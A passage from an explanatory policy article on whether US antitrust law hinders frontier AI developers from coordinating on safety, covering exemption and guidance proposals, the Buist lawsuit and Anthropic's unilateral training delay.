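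The Defense Production Act offers a less obvious route. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. But the president has to want such an agreement, and this administration hasn't shown much interest in one.

### Existing law, guidance or an exemption?

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

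Those who think existing law is enough worry that companies would misuse an antitrust exemption. One panelist recalled "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety, though that panelist also welcomed some guidance. Another thought a standards body could address safety concerns under current law. A third argued that the major developers had already shown they lack the right incentives, and wanted the government to regulate AI directly.

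Some critics outside the panel are harsher. In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They accept safety talks between developers, but want to structure them until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Miller, a corporate lawyer, takes a similar view of the existing rules. He says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests.

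Supporters of guidance agree that most safety cooperation is legal, but they think the antitrust agencies need to tell companies so. One panelist preferred guidance to an exemption partly because agencies can easily change it as the technology changes. The panelist also warned against letting agencies trade competition for safety, since they have no expertise in safety and other industries would soon ask for similar treatment. The agencies may issue guidance, since by June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines for cooperation between competitors. Several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work.

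The old guidelines wouldn't have helped the leading developers much. In them, the antitrust agencies promised not to challenge most groups with a combined market share of 20% or less, or research ventures that faced at least three independent competitors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to meet either condition, so new guidelines would have to treat safety work separately to help them.

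The argument for an exemption is that guidance can't stop a private lawsuit. In *Buist*, for example, the plaintiffs are consumers, who could have sued even if the FTC had approved the talks. One panelist thought any explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance to avoid a "slippery slope". The Law Reform Institute's draft bill, modeled on the 2015 sharing law, would exempt companies that exchange information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models, but would let the antitrust agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. It isn't clear that a promise to delay a model would count as information or assistance.

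For common tests and most exchanges of information, guidance and registration seem sufficient. Some risk of a lawsuit would remain, but companies routinely accept that kind of risk. But if companies agreed to slow down, they could face triple damages, and courts may condemn the agreement without hearing their reasons. Supporters of such an agreement are right that it needs an act of Congress.

But if Congress acts at all, a law that requires developers to slow down would do more than one that permits it. An antitrust exemption would protect the companies that agreed but would not bind a company that refused, and in the restraint game one refusal makes the agreement fail.

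### A reason to stay out, or an excuse?

Antitrust law is a convenient excuse for not cooperating on safety. A company that says its lawyers won't allow cooperation sounds responsible and doesn't have to explain what it would do if they allowed it.

Some evidence suggests that the concern about antitrust law is real. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance in 2024, long before the recent controversy. The Frontier Model Forum took a year to prepare its sharing agreement, and the Forum's director still wanted clearer antitrust guidance in June 2026.

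But there is little evidence that antitrust law keeps many companies out of safety bodies. The security professionals in the 2010 ENISA study ranked competition law among the least important barriers. Meta and Nvidia gave other reasons for opposing particular AI safety measures. The *Buist* lawsuit doesn't seem to have deterred SAFA's planners either. Six days after the plaintiffs sued, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were going ahead.

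Antitrust law probably does more to explain why developers haven't agreed to slow down. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* names it as a possible obstacle to the industry-wide coordination that Altman hoped for. Its effect is hard to separate from the fear that a competitor will race ahead, because both discourage such an agreement. An exemption from Congress would remove only the legal obstacle.

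Anthropic has since slowed its own work without making any agreement that a court could condemn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller experiments would continue. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

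The delay is short, and its direct effect is probably tiny. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That fits Anthropic's earlier argument that a company can't achieve much by pausing alone.

Other developers could legally copy the delay if each decided independently. If none does, antitrust law is unlikely to be the reason, though it could be. The *Buist* plaintiffs have treated a public essay as an offer and a favorable reply as acceptance, so a cautious lawyer might advise a competitor to wait before following Anthropic's example, or to follow it without mentioning Anthropic.
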